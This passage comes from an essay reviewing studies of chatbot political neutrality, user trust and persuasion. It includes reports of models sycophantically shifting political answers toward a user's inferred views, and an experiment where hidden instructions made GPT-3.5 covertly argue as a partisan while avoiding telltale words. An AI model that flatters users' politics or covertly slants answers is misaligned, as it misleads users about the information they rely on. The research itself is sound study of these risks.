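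Several Americans instead considered chatbots unbiased because they draw on many news sources with different points of view. An Indian interviewee described them as "nothing but a library", and another used the AI search tool Perplexity to get away from the "one-sided opinions" of officials and news channels. These people believe that a mixture of sources comes out neutral, which they can believe without thinking that machines lack motives. A chatbot's claim to have no opinions adds nothing to that belief because the claim isn't about sources.

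The links under an answer probably do more to support the expectation of impartiality. Most interviewees took them as an assurance of accuracy and seldom opened them. Only one asked how much each source contributed, worrying about an answer weighted 70% towards Fox News over CNN. That was a good question, because Grok often cited conservative groups in the Convovo study, and a long list of links does not make up for such a mix.

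Some interviewees asked chatbots to be impartial. One Indian football fan, who ranked chatbots below written reporting from the ground but above YouTube, told ChatGPT to be "blunt" and "unbiased". The fan would have had less reason to do this if they had assumed ChatGPT was already neutral.

In another set of interviews, described in Columbia Journalism Review, all twenty participants preferred using AI to going directly to a news publisher, and they also described AI platforms as less biased. Many of the Indian interviewees wanted to escape the slant of mainstream media, and they were uniformly negative about television news. Someone who thinks the news is badly biased can prefer a chatbot because it seems less biased and still expect it to have some bias.

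It is also harder to find out what people expect beforehand by studying regular users, because they have already read many chatbot answers, some of which probably included no-opinion claims. The American who said that chatbots don't have opinions may have reached this view independently or learned it from a chatbot. If people pick up the belief over months of use, an experiment that removes the claim from a single answer will underestimate the claim's effect.

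### A chatbot that gives voting advice

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland et al., 2025) describes a study of 331 German citizens in the week before the June 2024 European Parliament election. Participants discussed the parties with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered their questions, asked them to respond to policy statements and explained how their responses matched the parties' platforms. The median session lasted about ten minutes. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how fairly the chatbot had presented and compared the parties.

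Most participants thought it was balanced, while 9.9% thought it portrayed certain parties somewhat more positively than others and 1.6% thought it heavily favoured some. People further to the right were more likely to see bias. Each step rightwards on a scale from 0 to 10 multiplied the odds by about 1.3, so five steps would roughly quadruple them.

The participants were well to the left of Germans as a whole. Only 7% favoured the Christian Democratic parties, CDU and CSU, which later won 30% of the vote. A representative sample would probably have reported more bias.

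In follow-up interviews with ten of the participants, several said that they would trust political information only if it was neutral, and one wanted an outside company to certify that it was. Another said he would "never blindly rely on" a chatbot for something like an election. Yet few had questioned what this chatbot told them, and none could recall a specific example of bias. One interviewee with a negative attitude to AI had accepted the chatbot's recommendations at face value until reminded that it could be inaccurate, and only then noticed that it had echoed their opinions and never disagreed.

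The others may have noticed no imbalance because there was none. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure whether the comparisons were balanced, so their results can't show that anyone's trust was unwarranted. Participants also gave their ratings after the conversation, so the ratings mix what they expected with what they saw. About 88% of them had used Wahl-O-Mat, the voting quiz run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, and may have extended their confidence in it to a chatbot that worked in a similar way.

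### Infobot and the conspiracy believers

People who believe in conspiracy theories ought to be a hard case for any news source that claims to be neutral. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, tested them with a chatbot called Infobot. It offered eight headlines about climate change, four mainstream and four "alternative", including two that alleged a secret agenda. Participants chose at least four and read a summary of each. Infobot displayed summaries of articles that the researchers had selected, rather than composing answers as ChatGPT does.

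In a study of 177 US adults, conspiracy believers trusted Infobot more than other people did, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. Those with strong conspiracy beliefs gave it an average of 5.48 out of 7, compared with 4.39 from those with weak ones. A follow-up with 58 people, which sorted them by their beliefs about climate change, produced averages of 5.54 and 4.54.

Before they saw Infobot, all the participants read that news chatbots are "designed to present a balanced selection of news items". The study therefore can't show whether even very suspicious people would expect a chatbot to be neutral without being told. It also can't show what effect the description had, because every group read it. No one saw the same headlines on an ordinary website either, so the chatbot format may have had nothing to do with the result.

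Dubey and colleagues suggest that conspiracy believers valued seeing views they feel the mainstream media leave out. Age may also have contributed to the gap in trust in the larger study, where about half of the strong believers were between 26 and 40, compared with about 17% of the other group. The gap reappeared in the follow-up, where the groups were closer in age, but the sample of 58 people was small.

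Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* cites other research, by the media psychologist Jan-Philipp Stein and others, suggesting that conspiracy believers are among the people least likely to trust AI. Both findings can be true if these people distrust AI in general but respond well to a tool that gives their side half the headlines.

Giving each side half the headlines is a debatable form of impartiality on climate change, because climate scientists are nowhere near evenly divided. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, quotes Shreya Dubey, the study's lead author, as warning that the design "risks creating a false equivalence". Users may call a chatbot neutral because it treats their own side generously, so their impression of its neutrality is a poor guide to its slant.

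### Why polls of the public look different

Sean Westwood, who directs Dartmouth's Polarization Research Lab, says that neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral, which seems to contradict much of this. *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, the conservative Western Journal's account of the Post's test, also quotes him as calling this distrust "one of the few places in our modern political landscape where we can agree". His position gives his view some weight, but the quotation comes without figures by party or by how often people use chatbots. The German voting study suggests that the right is more suspicious than the left, although it involved a single chatbot and people who had just used it.

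The available polling that separates users from non-users measures trust in chatbots as a source of news. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, found that 20% of people across the countries it surveyed trust news from AI chatbots. The figure was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. By comparison, 37% of all respondents trust most news most of the time.

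These percentages are consistent only if about one in nine people surveyed were users. That suggests the Institute counted as users only people who get news from chatbots, not everyone who has ever tried one. A group of 1,000 people would then include about 110 users, of whom 48 trust chatbots for news, and 890 non-users, of whom 151 do, which gives the overall 20%. The overall figure mostly reflects people who don't use chatbots for news, though some of them may use chatbots for other things.

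Pew Research Center found a similar imbalance when it surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Three quarters said they never got news from chatbots and another 16% said they rarely did, which leaves about one in eleven who did so more often. By contrast, about 37 of the 53 weekly users whom Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues interviewed showed or described using chatbots to look up information or updates. These findings can both be right partly because the interviews covered regular users and the poll covered the general public.

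The polls also ask about different things. People may distrust news from a chatbot because it invents facts, even if they think it has no political agenda. One of the Indian interviewees had caught chatbots fabricating details of legal cases but still generally trusted them to give a balanced view. A pollster who asked only about trust could not have told the two judgements apart. To find out how many people expect impartiality, pollsters would have to ask whether a chatbot's answers tend to favour a side, and break down the replies by party and frequency of use.

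People answering a poll also judge chatbots in general, whereas a user judges a particular answer, and the two judgements can differ widely. The German interviewees were wary of chatbots as a source of information but seldom questioned the one they had just used. So Westwood could be right about what voters say about AI, and those same voters could still accept a chatbot's answer about rent control as fair.

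People who expected fair answers may have been more willing to start using chatbots, and people who got bad answers may have stopped. The difference in trust between users and non-users therefore does not show that using chatbots makes people trust them. Even among users, fewer than half expressed trust.

A chatbot's claim to have no opinions can add little to the confidence of someone who already believes chatbots are fair, though it may give her a reason not to recheck an answer that seems one-sided. Someone who distrusts the company behind the chatbot will probably discount the claim. It could matter most to people like the interviewee who tried to explain a judgement about chatbot bias and got stuck on the question "Where does it get the information?" The claim may reassure such a person, but it doesn't explain where the information comes from.

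## Do users notice when an answer leans?

Users trust a slanted answer too much only if they miss the slant or don't mind it. If a user notices that an answer about rent control leaves out the effect on housing supply, and discounts the answer accordingly, an opening claim to have no opinion has done her little harm. Several studies have measured how people judge political answers from AI models, but none compared answers with and without a no-opinion claim. They can therefore show whether readers notice slant, but not whether the claim makes them less likely to notice it.

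### When researchers ask people to look for slant

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The raters made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each, without knowing which model had written which answer (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

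On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats saw a left slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. Republicans saw it in all eight, and thought it was stronger than Democrats did.

Raters saw about four times as much left slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Their average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were not statistically distinguishable from neutral. They saw the second-largest left slant in models from xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, has promised to make its Grok model politically neutral.

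When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw it as left-leaning. The model openly recommended abolition, so a reader could have spotted the slant without noticing what was missing. An assistant that first says it has no opinion is less likely to end with a recommendation, so its user would have to judge the slant from which points it includes and how it frames them.

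The raters also had help that ordinary users don't get. Grimmer told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that the team asked which of two answers was more biased, or whether both or neither were. Nobody prompts someone who asks a chatbot about the death penalty to look for bias, and she sees only one answer. It is much easier to notice that an answer omits an argument when another answer beside it includes it. The study shows that people can perceive slant in these answers, but it probably overstates how often ordinary users do.

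The average rating of an answer can also fall left of neutral when most readers noticed no slant. This would happen if, out of 100 readers, 30 called the answer left-leaning, 10 called it right-leaning and 60 saw no slant. With 180,126 evaluations, researchers can detect quite small departures from neutral. To show how many users would miss the slant in an answer, they would need to report the share of people who saw none.

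The models also date from spring 2025, and the companies have since replaced them several times. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second run that gave different results with models available by late summer 2025. Raters placed Grok furthest to the left, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant. Democrats still saw a left slant in three of the five models, so the finding that both parties see slant has held up better than the ranking of companies.

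It isn't clear how much slant there is to notice in newer models' answers. The Washington Post found that 80% of GPT-5.5's short answers contained only a left-leaning position. A critic on the forum LessWrong got similar results with the Post's method in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, but the share fell to 62% without the thirty-word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. Ordinary answers may be less balanced than that drop suggests, because the measure counts an answer as two-sided once it includes a position from each side, even if one gets three paragraphs and the other a closing sentence. Some of the longer answers could still lean in a way that is harder for readers to see.

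### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by whether people on opposite sides of an issue approve of an answer. On their definition, a neutral answer has to meet two conditions:

- No other available answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. Economists call the set of answers that pass this test the Pareto frontier.
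- Among the answers on that frontier, it has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. If s₁ and s₂ are the two approval scores, it minimises |s₁ − s₂|.

They call the result the point of maximum equal approval. Approval matters as well as equality because an answer that both sides dislike also treats them equally, and so, in a sense, does a refusal to answer.

To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 issues that depend on values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick gave their default answers. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

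The 7,434 US participants each stated their position on four issues, then read and rated one randomly chosen answer on each issue. They didn't know which model had written an answer or what instructions the model had received. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response" and 0.75 means agreeing.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
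|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default answers show why the definition needs both conditions. The two sides approved of them almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answers. Grok's approval was also near-equal only on average, since liberals approved of its abortion answers more than conservatives did, and conservatives approved more of its deportation answers. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%.

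For every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The researchers present this as evidence that people who disagree about an issue can agree on what makes a good answer. The agreement is fairly weak, since 0.60 is closer to indifference than to approval. Approval was also significantly lower for politically charged questions, which many real users ask.

The other four models' default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, which fits the slant that Westwood's raters reported. But conservatives still gave GPT's default answers 0.60, only eight points below the balanced ones. Many conservatives, then, either didn't notice the lean in these answers or found them acceptable despite it, and in either case they could trust a slanted answer.

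### Does agreement hide slant?

People liked answers that took their own side about six points more than balanced answers, which is unsurprising and doesn't show that they mistook agreement for balance. The fairness ratings are more revealing, because people considered a one-sided answer about as fair as a balanced one when it was on their side. When Stray and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that "This AI response is fair", the average fell by no more than 2% between an answer that argued only the participant's side and one that presented both.

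This is good evidence that people can be less critical of a slanted answer when they agree with it, because the researchers decided which answers would be one-sided and assigned them at random. It doesn't show whether participants missed the slant or noticed and excused it. They may also have used "fair" to mean little more than "good". Ratings of approval, bias, fairness and inclusion were so strongly correlated that the researchers treat them as measures of a single attitude. If they are, a questionnaire like this can't cleanly separate how neutral users think an assistant is from how much they trust it, although the suspicion about no-opinion claims depends on perceived neutrality raising trust.

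In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones, including those slanted towards their own party. He concludes, more optimistically, that Americans don't, on the whole, want chatbots to echo their politics.

The two results may differ because of how each team identified slant. Hall's team used raters' judgements to sort answers into slanted and unslanted. Raters may call an answer unslanted because they like it, which would fill the unslanted group with well-liked answers even if people had no preference for balance. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the slant into the answers, and found that people preferred answers that favoured their own side, but only slightly. Both studies suggest that a balanced chatbot wouldn't lose many users.

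People can also see slant in a balanced answer. Those with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer on abortion than for the one on their side. On whether to move money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer than for the one on their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

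Users may therefore misjudge fairness, both by accepting an answer that favours their side and by objecting to one that includes their opponents' case. If so, a left-leaning answer will trouble conservatives more than liberals, and the people best placed to notice the slant will be those it is least likely to persuade. Undecided users lack this partisan reaction, and they may also know too little about the dispute to recognise that an argument is missing.

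Models may make users more likely to agree with their answers by adapting to the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models on three tests of political views. All six leaned left when the researchers gave no information about who was asking, but their answers shifted substantially when the prompt identified the user as a conservative Republican. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

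A conservative who mentions her politics may therefore get a conservative-leaning answer, even from a model that leans left in most tests. She would have less reason to complain than Westwood's raters, who judged answers to questions that didn't mention the user's politics. Users who don't notice when an answer echoes their politics, like the interviewee in the German voting study, would be hard to find in a study that shows everyone the same answers.

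*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) offers a further hint that people trust political answers easily. In March 2024, the researchers invited 303 people to put ten questions of their own to GPT-4 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers to political questions scored about 0.31 points higher than other answers after the researchers allowed for demographics and citations. After reading the questions, the researchers suggested that people had often framed political ones to fit what they already believed, and so got answers they were inclined to trust.

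That explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They didn't measure whether the answers were slanted or agreed with the participants. Participants also chose their own questions, so the political ones may have been easier to answer. Factual questions had a similar advantage of 0.37 points, and a question could be both political and factual. The statistical result is also fragile. The margin of error on the 0.31 runs from almost zero to about 0.62, and the analysis treats each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

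By contrast, the balanced chatbot in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* earned slightly more trust than the one that always agreed with participants. Constant agreement may be easier to notice over a whole conversation than in a single answer. But the experiment divided only 83 people among three chatbots, so such a small difference is weak evidence.

After talking to the chatbot, participants in this experiment discussed the same social issue with another person by text. Those who had faced the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more than the others, even though they trusted it less. The chatbot's opposition was open, so the result offers little evidence about slant that people miss, but it does show that people can notice a chatbot's position and still be influenced by it.

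### Seeming neutral and being right

Even if users judged perfectly how balanced an answer was, they couldn't infer from that whether its claims were true. On a question of fact, an answer can be balanced without being accurate, as with Infobot's even split between mainstream and alternative climate headlines.

Hall accepts that his method has limits. He told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh users' perceptions of slant, and that neutrality is "not a panacea". As an example of what can go wrong, he points to a February 2024 exchange in which a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and left it to each person to decide which was worse. Google quickly fixed the problem.

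Hall also raised the question, for future research, of whether a chatbot could seem biased merely by taking the tone of "I'll just tell you facts". That would complicate the theory of implied neutrality, because "I have no opinions" has a similar tone.

An answer can also be accurate and slanted, in which case checking its facts wouldn't reveal the slant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's factually accurate summaries of two historical events left readers with slightly more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did.

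For this reason, Stray and colleagues limited their study to disputes about values. They asked whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, and not whether the climate is changing. They also argue that their definition should push models towards the truth, because each side will object to weak versions of its own arguments and misleading versions of its opponents'. They leave testing this to future work.

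Users on either side of an issue may not always notice when an answer leans, because they can object only to errors and omissions they recognise. If an answer about rent control leaves out a consequence that neither tenants nor landlords have thought about, both may approve of it. A definition of neutrality based on approval from both sides therefore can't by itself identify cases in which people approve too readily. Measuring undue trust requires a standard independent of users' reactions, such as a check of which arguments the answer included and whether its claims were true.

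Stray and colleagues reject the stricter standard, proposed by some critics, that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's political views. They argue that such a chatbot would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind, and that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade. Researchers therefore can't infer slant from a change of opinion alone, or accuracy from high approval alone.

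### Balance and the language of balance

Users may trust a balanced answer because it presents both sides well or because it sounds careful. The first reason justifies their trust, at least in the answer's balance. But users who trust an answer for its careful language, such as "I have no opinions," would trust a slanted answer just as easily if it used the same language.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected ordinary answers from models, then collected others after telling the models to take a neutral stance. Raters saw less slant in the answers given under that instruction and thought they were of higher quality. They were also more likely to trust these answers and to say they would consider using the model. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the drop in perceived left-leaning bias was greatest among Republicans, whose interest in using the models rose modestly.

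With the instruction, the models' answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides", according to Harrison. At least some of the answers also explained the dispute better. For example, a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty acknowledged uncertainty, presented strong arguments from both sides and noted that states remain divided. The researchers attribute the drop in perceived slant to the more ambivalent wording, but the arguments changed too, so raters could have been responding to either.

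Stray and colleagues' balanced answers have the same limitation. They gave each side a paragraph, which is a simple form of real balance, and closed by acknowledging reasonable disagreement, which makes an answer sound balanced. Participants who liked these answers praised both the even presentation and the respectful, neutral tone. The study didn't include a one-sided answer with the same closing sentence, so we can't tell how much of the approval was due to that sentence.

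An experiment by Ding and colleagues separated the appearance of support from its substance, though it tested citations rather than political balance. Participants were randomly assigned to see no citation, one or five after each answer. Some got links relevant to the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

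Each citation appeared as a bare number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the other 90%, a good link and an irrelevant one looked identical, so any extra trust in those answers must have come from the presence of a citation rather than its quality.

Answers with random links scored about 0.27 points lower on trust than answers with relevant ones. When people checked a random link, they gave the answer 7.55 on average, which was about half a point below the usual score for an answer with citations and no higher than for an answer without any. But they checked too few links to lower the overall average much, so checking can't explain much of the 0.27-point gap. Chance differences between the groups of participants may explain the rest.

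Descriptions of a model can work in a similar way. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, found that users' ratings of a language model reflected what they had been led to expect more than how it performed. A claim to have no opinions is also a description, and it could lead users to expect fairness, which could affect how they read the answer. But expecting a model to be good is different from expecting it to be impartial, and people bring political loyalties to judgements of impartiality that they don't bring to judgements of quality.

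Telling the two kinds of trust apart would take an experiment with four versions of an answer. On the death penalty, for example, researchers could write one version that argues only for abolition and another that gives both sides equally strong arguments, then add the same careful phrases to a copy of each. If the phrases made the one-sided answer seem fairer, users would be trusting it more than it deserved. If only the opposing arguments made a difference, users would be better judges of balance than the citation results suggest. None of the studies of political answers discussed here made this comparison.

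Hall suggests that developers could measure how slanted their models seem to the public and adjust them accordingly. If careful phrases alone make answers seem less slanted, a company that follows this advice could train its model to sound balanced without making its answers any more balanced. Users would then find the remaining slant harder to notice.

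## Do slanted answers change people's views when no lean is announced?

A user can miss the slant in an answer about rent control without changing how she votes. Several experiments have tested whether slanted text changes people's views when nobody has told them it is slanted. It usually does, though often only slightly. None of these experiments varied whether the source claimed to have no opinion, so they measure the effect of slant by itself.

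### Three versions of one model

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to talk freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Participants knew they were talking to an AI model, but not that it might be biased.

The researchers created each version by adding hidden instructions to every message a participant sent. The conservative version's instructions included "Respond as a radical right US Republican" and specified which positions to support. The liberal version had equivalent instructions to respond as a radical left Democrat, and the neutral version was instructed to respond as a neutral US citizen. To make the slant less obvious, the researchers told the partisan versions not to use words such as "conservative" or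 "liberal". They also told all three versions to keep their answers short and avoid the first person.

As in the Washington Post's test, the ban on the first person discouraged every version from saying "I have no opinions". The slant was probably also stronger than in most assistants' ordinary answers.

### Opinions on unfamiliar subjects

In one task, participants discussed two policies that few people have firm views about. One was a policy that conservatives tend to support, either covenant marriage (which requires counselling beforehand and restricts divorce) or a foreign policy in which the United States acts alone. The other was a policy that liberals tend to support, either zoning for apartment buildings or the Lacey Act of 1900, which penalises illegal trafficking in wildlife and plants. Participants rated a statement such as "I support laws that expand multifamily zoning" before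 and after sending the chatbot at least three messages.

On the conservative subjects, Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved towards support, compared with those who talked to the neutral one. The liberal version reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans. On the liberal subjects, the conservative version reduced support in both parties, and this effect was the largest. In the researchers' statistical model, talking to the conservative version roughly quadrupled the odds of a bigger shift to the right in each party.

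The other three comparisons showed no significant difference from the neutral version. The conservative version didn't make Republicans more supportive of the conservative subjects, and the liberal version didn't make either party more supportive of the liberal ones. Fisher and colleagues suggest that these participants already agreed, or came to agree after talking to the neutral version, which left little room for a further shift.

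One published conversation shows slant without a stated opinion. A Republican asked the conservative version of the chatbot what multifamily zoning was and began to like the idea because it could help people who can't afford to buy a home. The chatbot agreed in one sentence that it could provide more housing, then said that "some argue" it leads to overcrowding, traffic and lower property values. When the participant suggested that expensive buildings might be less of a problem, the chatbot listed more objections from opponents. The participant said the chatbot had made "great points" and went from agreeing with the statement to strongly disagreeing.

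The chatbot attributed its main objections to other people, so its answers could pass for a report on the debate and could easily have opened with "As an AI, I have no personal opinions." Most participants weren't looking for opinions. About 81% of first questions asked what the subject was, and only about 6% of participants asked what the chatbot thought.

### Dividing a city's money

In the other task, participants imagined being mayors with leftover money to divide between public safety, veterans' services, schools and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with the same version of the chatbot, and made a final decision. The conservative version's instructions favoured public safety and veterans, and the liberal version's favoured schools and welfare.

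The table shows how Democrats changed their budgets after talking to the conservative version. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference from the neutral group at least this large if the slant had no effect.

| Area | Average change in share of budget (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value, compared with neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | −5.7 | −9.0 to −2.4 | below 0.01 |
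| Welfare | −2.7 | −4.7 to −0.8 | 0.08 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | +0.8 to +5.2 | 0.13 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | +3.0 to +8.0 | below 0.01 |

With $10 million to divide, the average Democrat would have moved about $840,000 from schools and welfare to public safety and veterans. That is a substantial change after a conversation that typically lasted about five messages.

Some of the change may have had nothing to do with slant. People may revise a budget after discussing it with anyone, so the comparison with the neutral version matters. Only the changes for schools and veterans' services differed significantly from those in the neutral group at the usual 0.05 threshold. The changes for welfare and public safety went in the expected direction, but the evidence that slant caused them is weaker.

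Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved the other way. On average, they gave 5.0 points more to schools and 3.4 points more to welfare. They cut public safety by 6.6 points and veterans' services by 1.8, though the latter cut was too small to distinguish from no change.

We can learn less about no-opinion claims from the budget task than from the opinion task, because much of the slant was open advice. Forty-eight percent of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, and the partisan versions readily gave one. When one participant objected that schools were already underfunded, the chatbot repeated that public safety and veterans' services "should take precedence". An assistant that claims to have no opinions would be less likely to answer that way. The participants also weren't running a real city, so following the advice had no consequences for them.

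Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, such as appeals to values or authority, and found no significant difference between the three versions. Their framing did differ. For example, the conservative version focused more on security and defence than the neutral one, while the liberal version differed most from the neutral one in its use of economic and fairness arguments. A user watching for pushy rhetoric could easily have missed these differences.

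### Does noticing the slant protect people?

After both tasks, the researchers asked participants whether the models had seemed biased. Of those who had talked to a partisan version, 54% said the models likely or definitely had. About 15% of those who had talked to the neutral version said the same, a figure inferred from the published group sizes. Participants could therefore tell the versions apart to some extent, but nearly half of those with a partisan version missed its slant, even though it had been instructed to answer as a "radical".

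Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference, in either task, in how much the bias influenced participants who noticed it and those who didn't. If the two groups were in fact equally influenced, distrust may not be enough to stop people relying on a slanted answer. But the comparison can't establish whether noticing bias protects anyone, because the researchers didn't control who noticed it. For instance, a chatbot that argued its side more forcefully might have made its bias more obvious and also changed more minds, which would hide any protection from noticing. The researchers also warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

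The statistical test could also miss a real effect of noticing bias. It scored shifts to the right as positive and shifts to the left as negative, then estimated one effect of noticing for the liberal and conservative versions of the chatbot together. Suppose noticing halved the influence of both, so that the conservative version moved people by +1 instead of +2 and the liberal version by −1 instead of −2. Noticing would lower the score by one point in the conservative group and raise it by one point in the liberal group, so its average effect would be about zero. Estimating the effect separately for each version would solve this problem.

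The same weakness affects the more hopeful finding that people who know more about AI are harder to influence. On the conservative subjects, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved less to the right. The researchers interpret this as resistance to bias. But their model estimates that these Democrats moved further left whichever version they talked to, so the conservative version would have influenced them less and the liberal version more. Knowledge of AI made no significant difference for Republicans or on the liberal subjects, and in the budget task it came close to significance in only two of eight tests.

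This comparison doesn't show causation either, because participants rated their own knowledge and those who claimed more of it differed in other ways. Democrats who claimed more knowledge were younger (34 on average, versus 40), and Republicans who did were better educated and more often men. Fisher and colleagues call the finding a hypothesis for further research. They also suggest, with only weak support from their data, that AI education could be a more robust remedy than changing the models alone.

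### The neutral version moved people too

The researchers also gave each version the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the statements, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. Yet after talking to the neutral version, both Republicans and Democrats became more supportive of the Lacey Act and multifamily zoning, the two liberal topics.

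Fisher and colleagues suggest that this happened because the subjects were obscure and had several sides. Party leaders usually signal to their supporters which side to take, but they rarely talk about the Lacey Act. A conservative who learns about it from a chatbot might like its criminal penalties, even though environmental laws generally appeal more to liberals.

The rating scale may also have contributed. Before the conversation, participants could answer "I don't know enough to say", which counted as zero. Afterwards they had to agree or disagree, so the score of anyone who had started at zero had to change. Most participants said they had no prior knowledge of the liberal topics. Someone who has just learned that a law punishes wildlife traffickers will probably support it, even if the explanation was fair.

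GPT-3.5 may have had a liberal slant that the instruction to be neutral didn't remove. The shift alone isn't enough to tell whether it did, but it does show that an assistant's answers can change users' views even when it declines to take sides. It also complicates the other results, because the researchers compared the partisan versions with a chatbot that was itself changing people's opinions.

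### When nobody asks for a slant

The study of history summaries by Shu and colleagues is closer to ordinary use, since most users don't tell a chatbot to answer as a radical Republican. For some of the summaries, the researchers asked GPT-4o only to write as a historian and teacher, without requesting a political slant.

The 1,912 participants, recruited to resemble the US population, read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The researchers randomly assigned them to read summaries from Wikipedia or summaries from GPT-4o with default, liberal or conservative framing. The GPT-4o summaries were all factually accurate.

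Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). In the table, Cohen's d is the difference from Wikipedia divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers often describe a d of 0.2 as small.

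| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of those with a deliberate liberal framing. A difference of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full step to the left, such as from moderate to somewhat liberal, if the others didn't move. A random reader of the default summaries would give more liberal answers than a random Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

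The result for the default summaries is also less secure than the result for the liberal framing. The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, about 0.2 points each. The default summaries had no significant effect within any of these groups. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The overall finding for the default summaries therefore needs replication.

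A comparison with Wikipedia can't show which text was slanted, either. If Wikipedia's accounts leaned right, a balanced summary would also have produced more liberal answers than Wikipedia did. But Shu and colleagues have other evidence that GPT-4o leans left on this kind of history. It tended to give liberal framings to a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black riots, even when it wasn't told to write as a historian and teacher.

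The researchers chose events that most people know little about. Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, said in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because many people already have strong views about them. Fisher and colleagues chose obscure subjects for much the same reason. The evidence that slant changes opinions is therefore strongest for subjects people know little about, which are also subjects a user might ask a chatbot to explain.

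In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell said that small effects could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. He told Dolan that this would need further research. The effects might not compound, because a tenth summary with the same framing may have little left to change, and a user may hear the other side in between. Shu's and Fisher's teams both measured opinions soon after people read the text, so it isn't clear whether even a single shift lasts.

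### News chatbots and writing assistants

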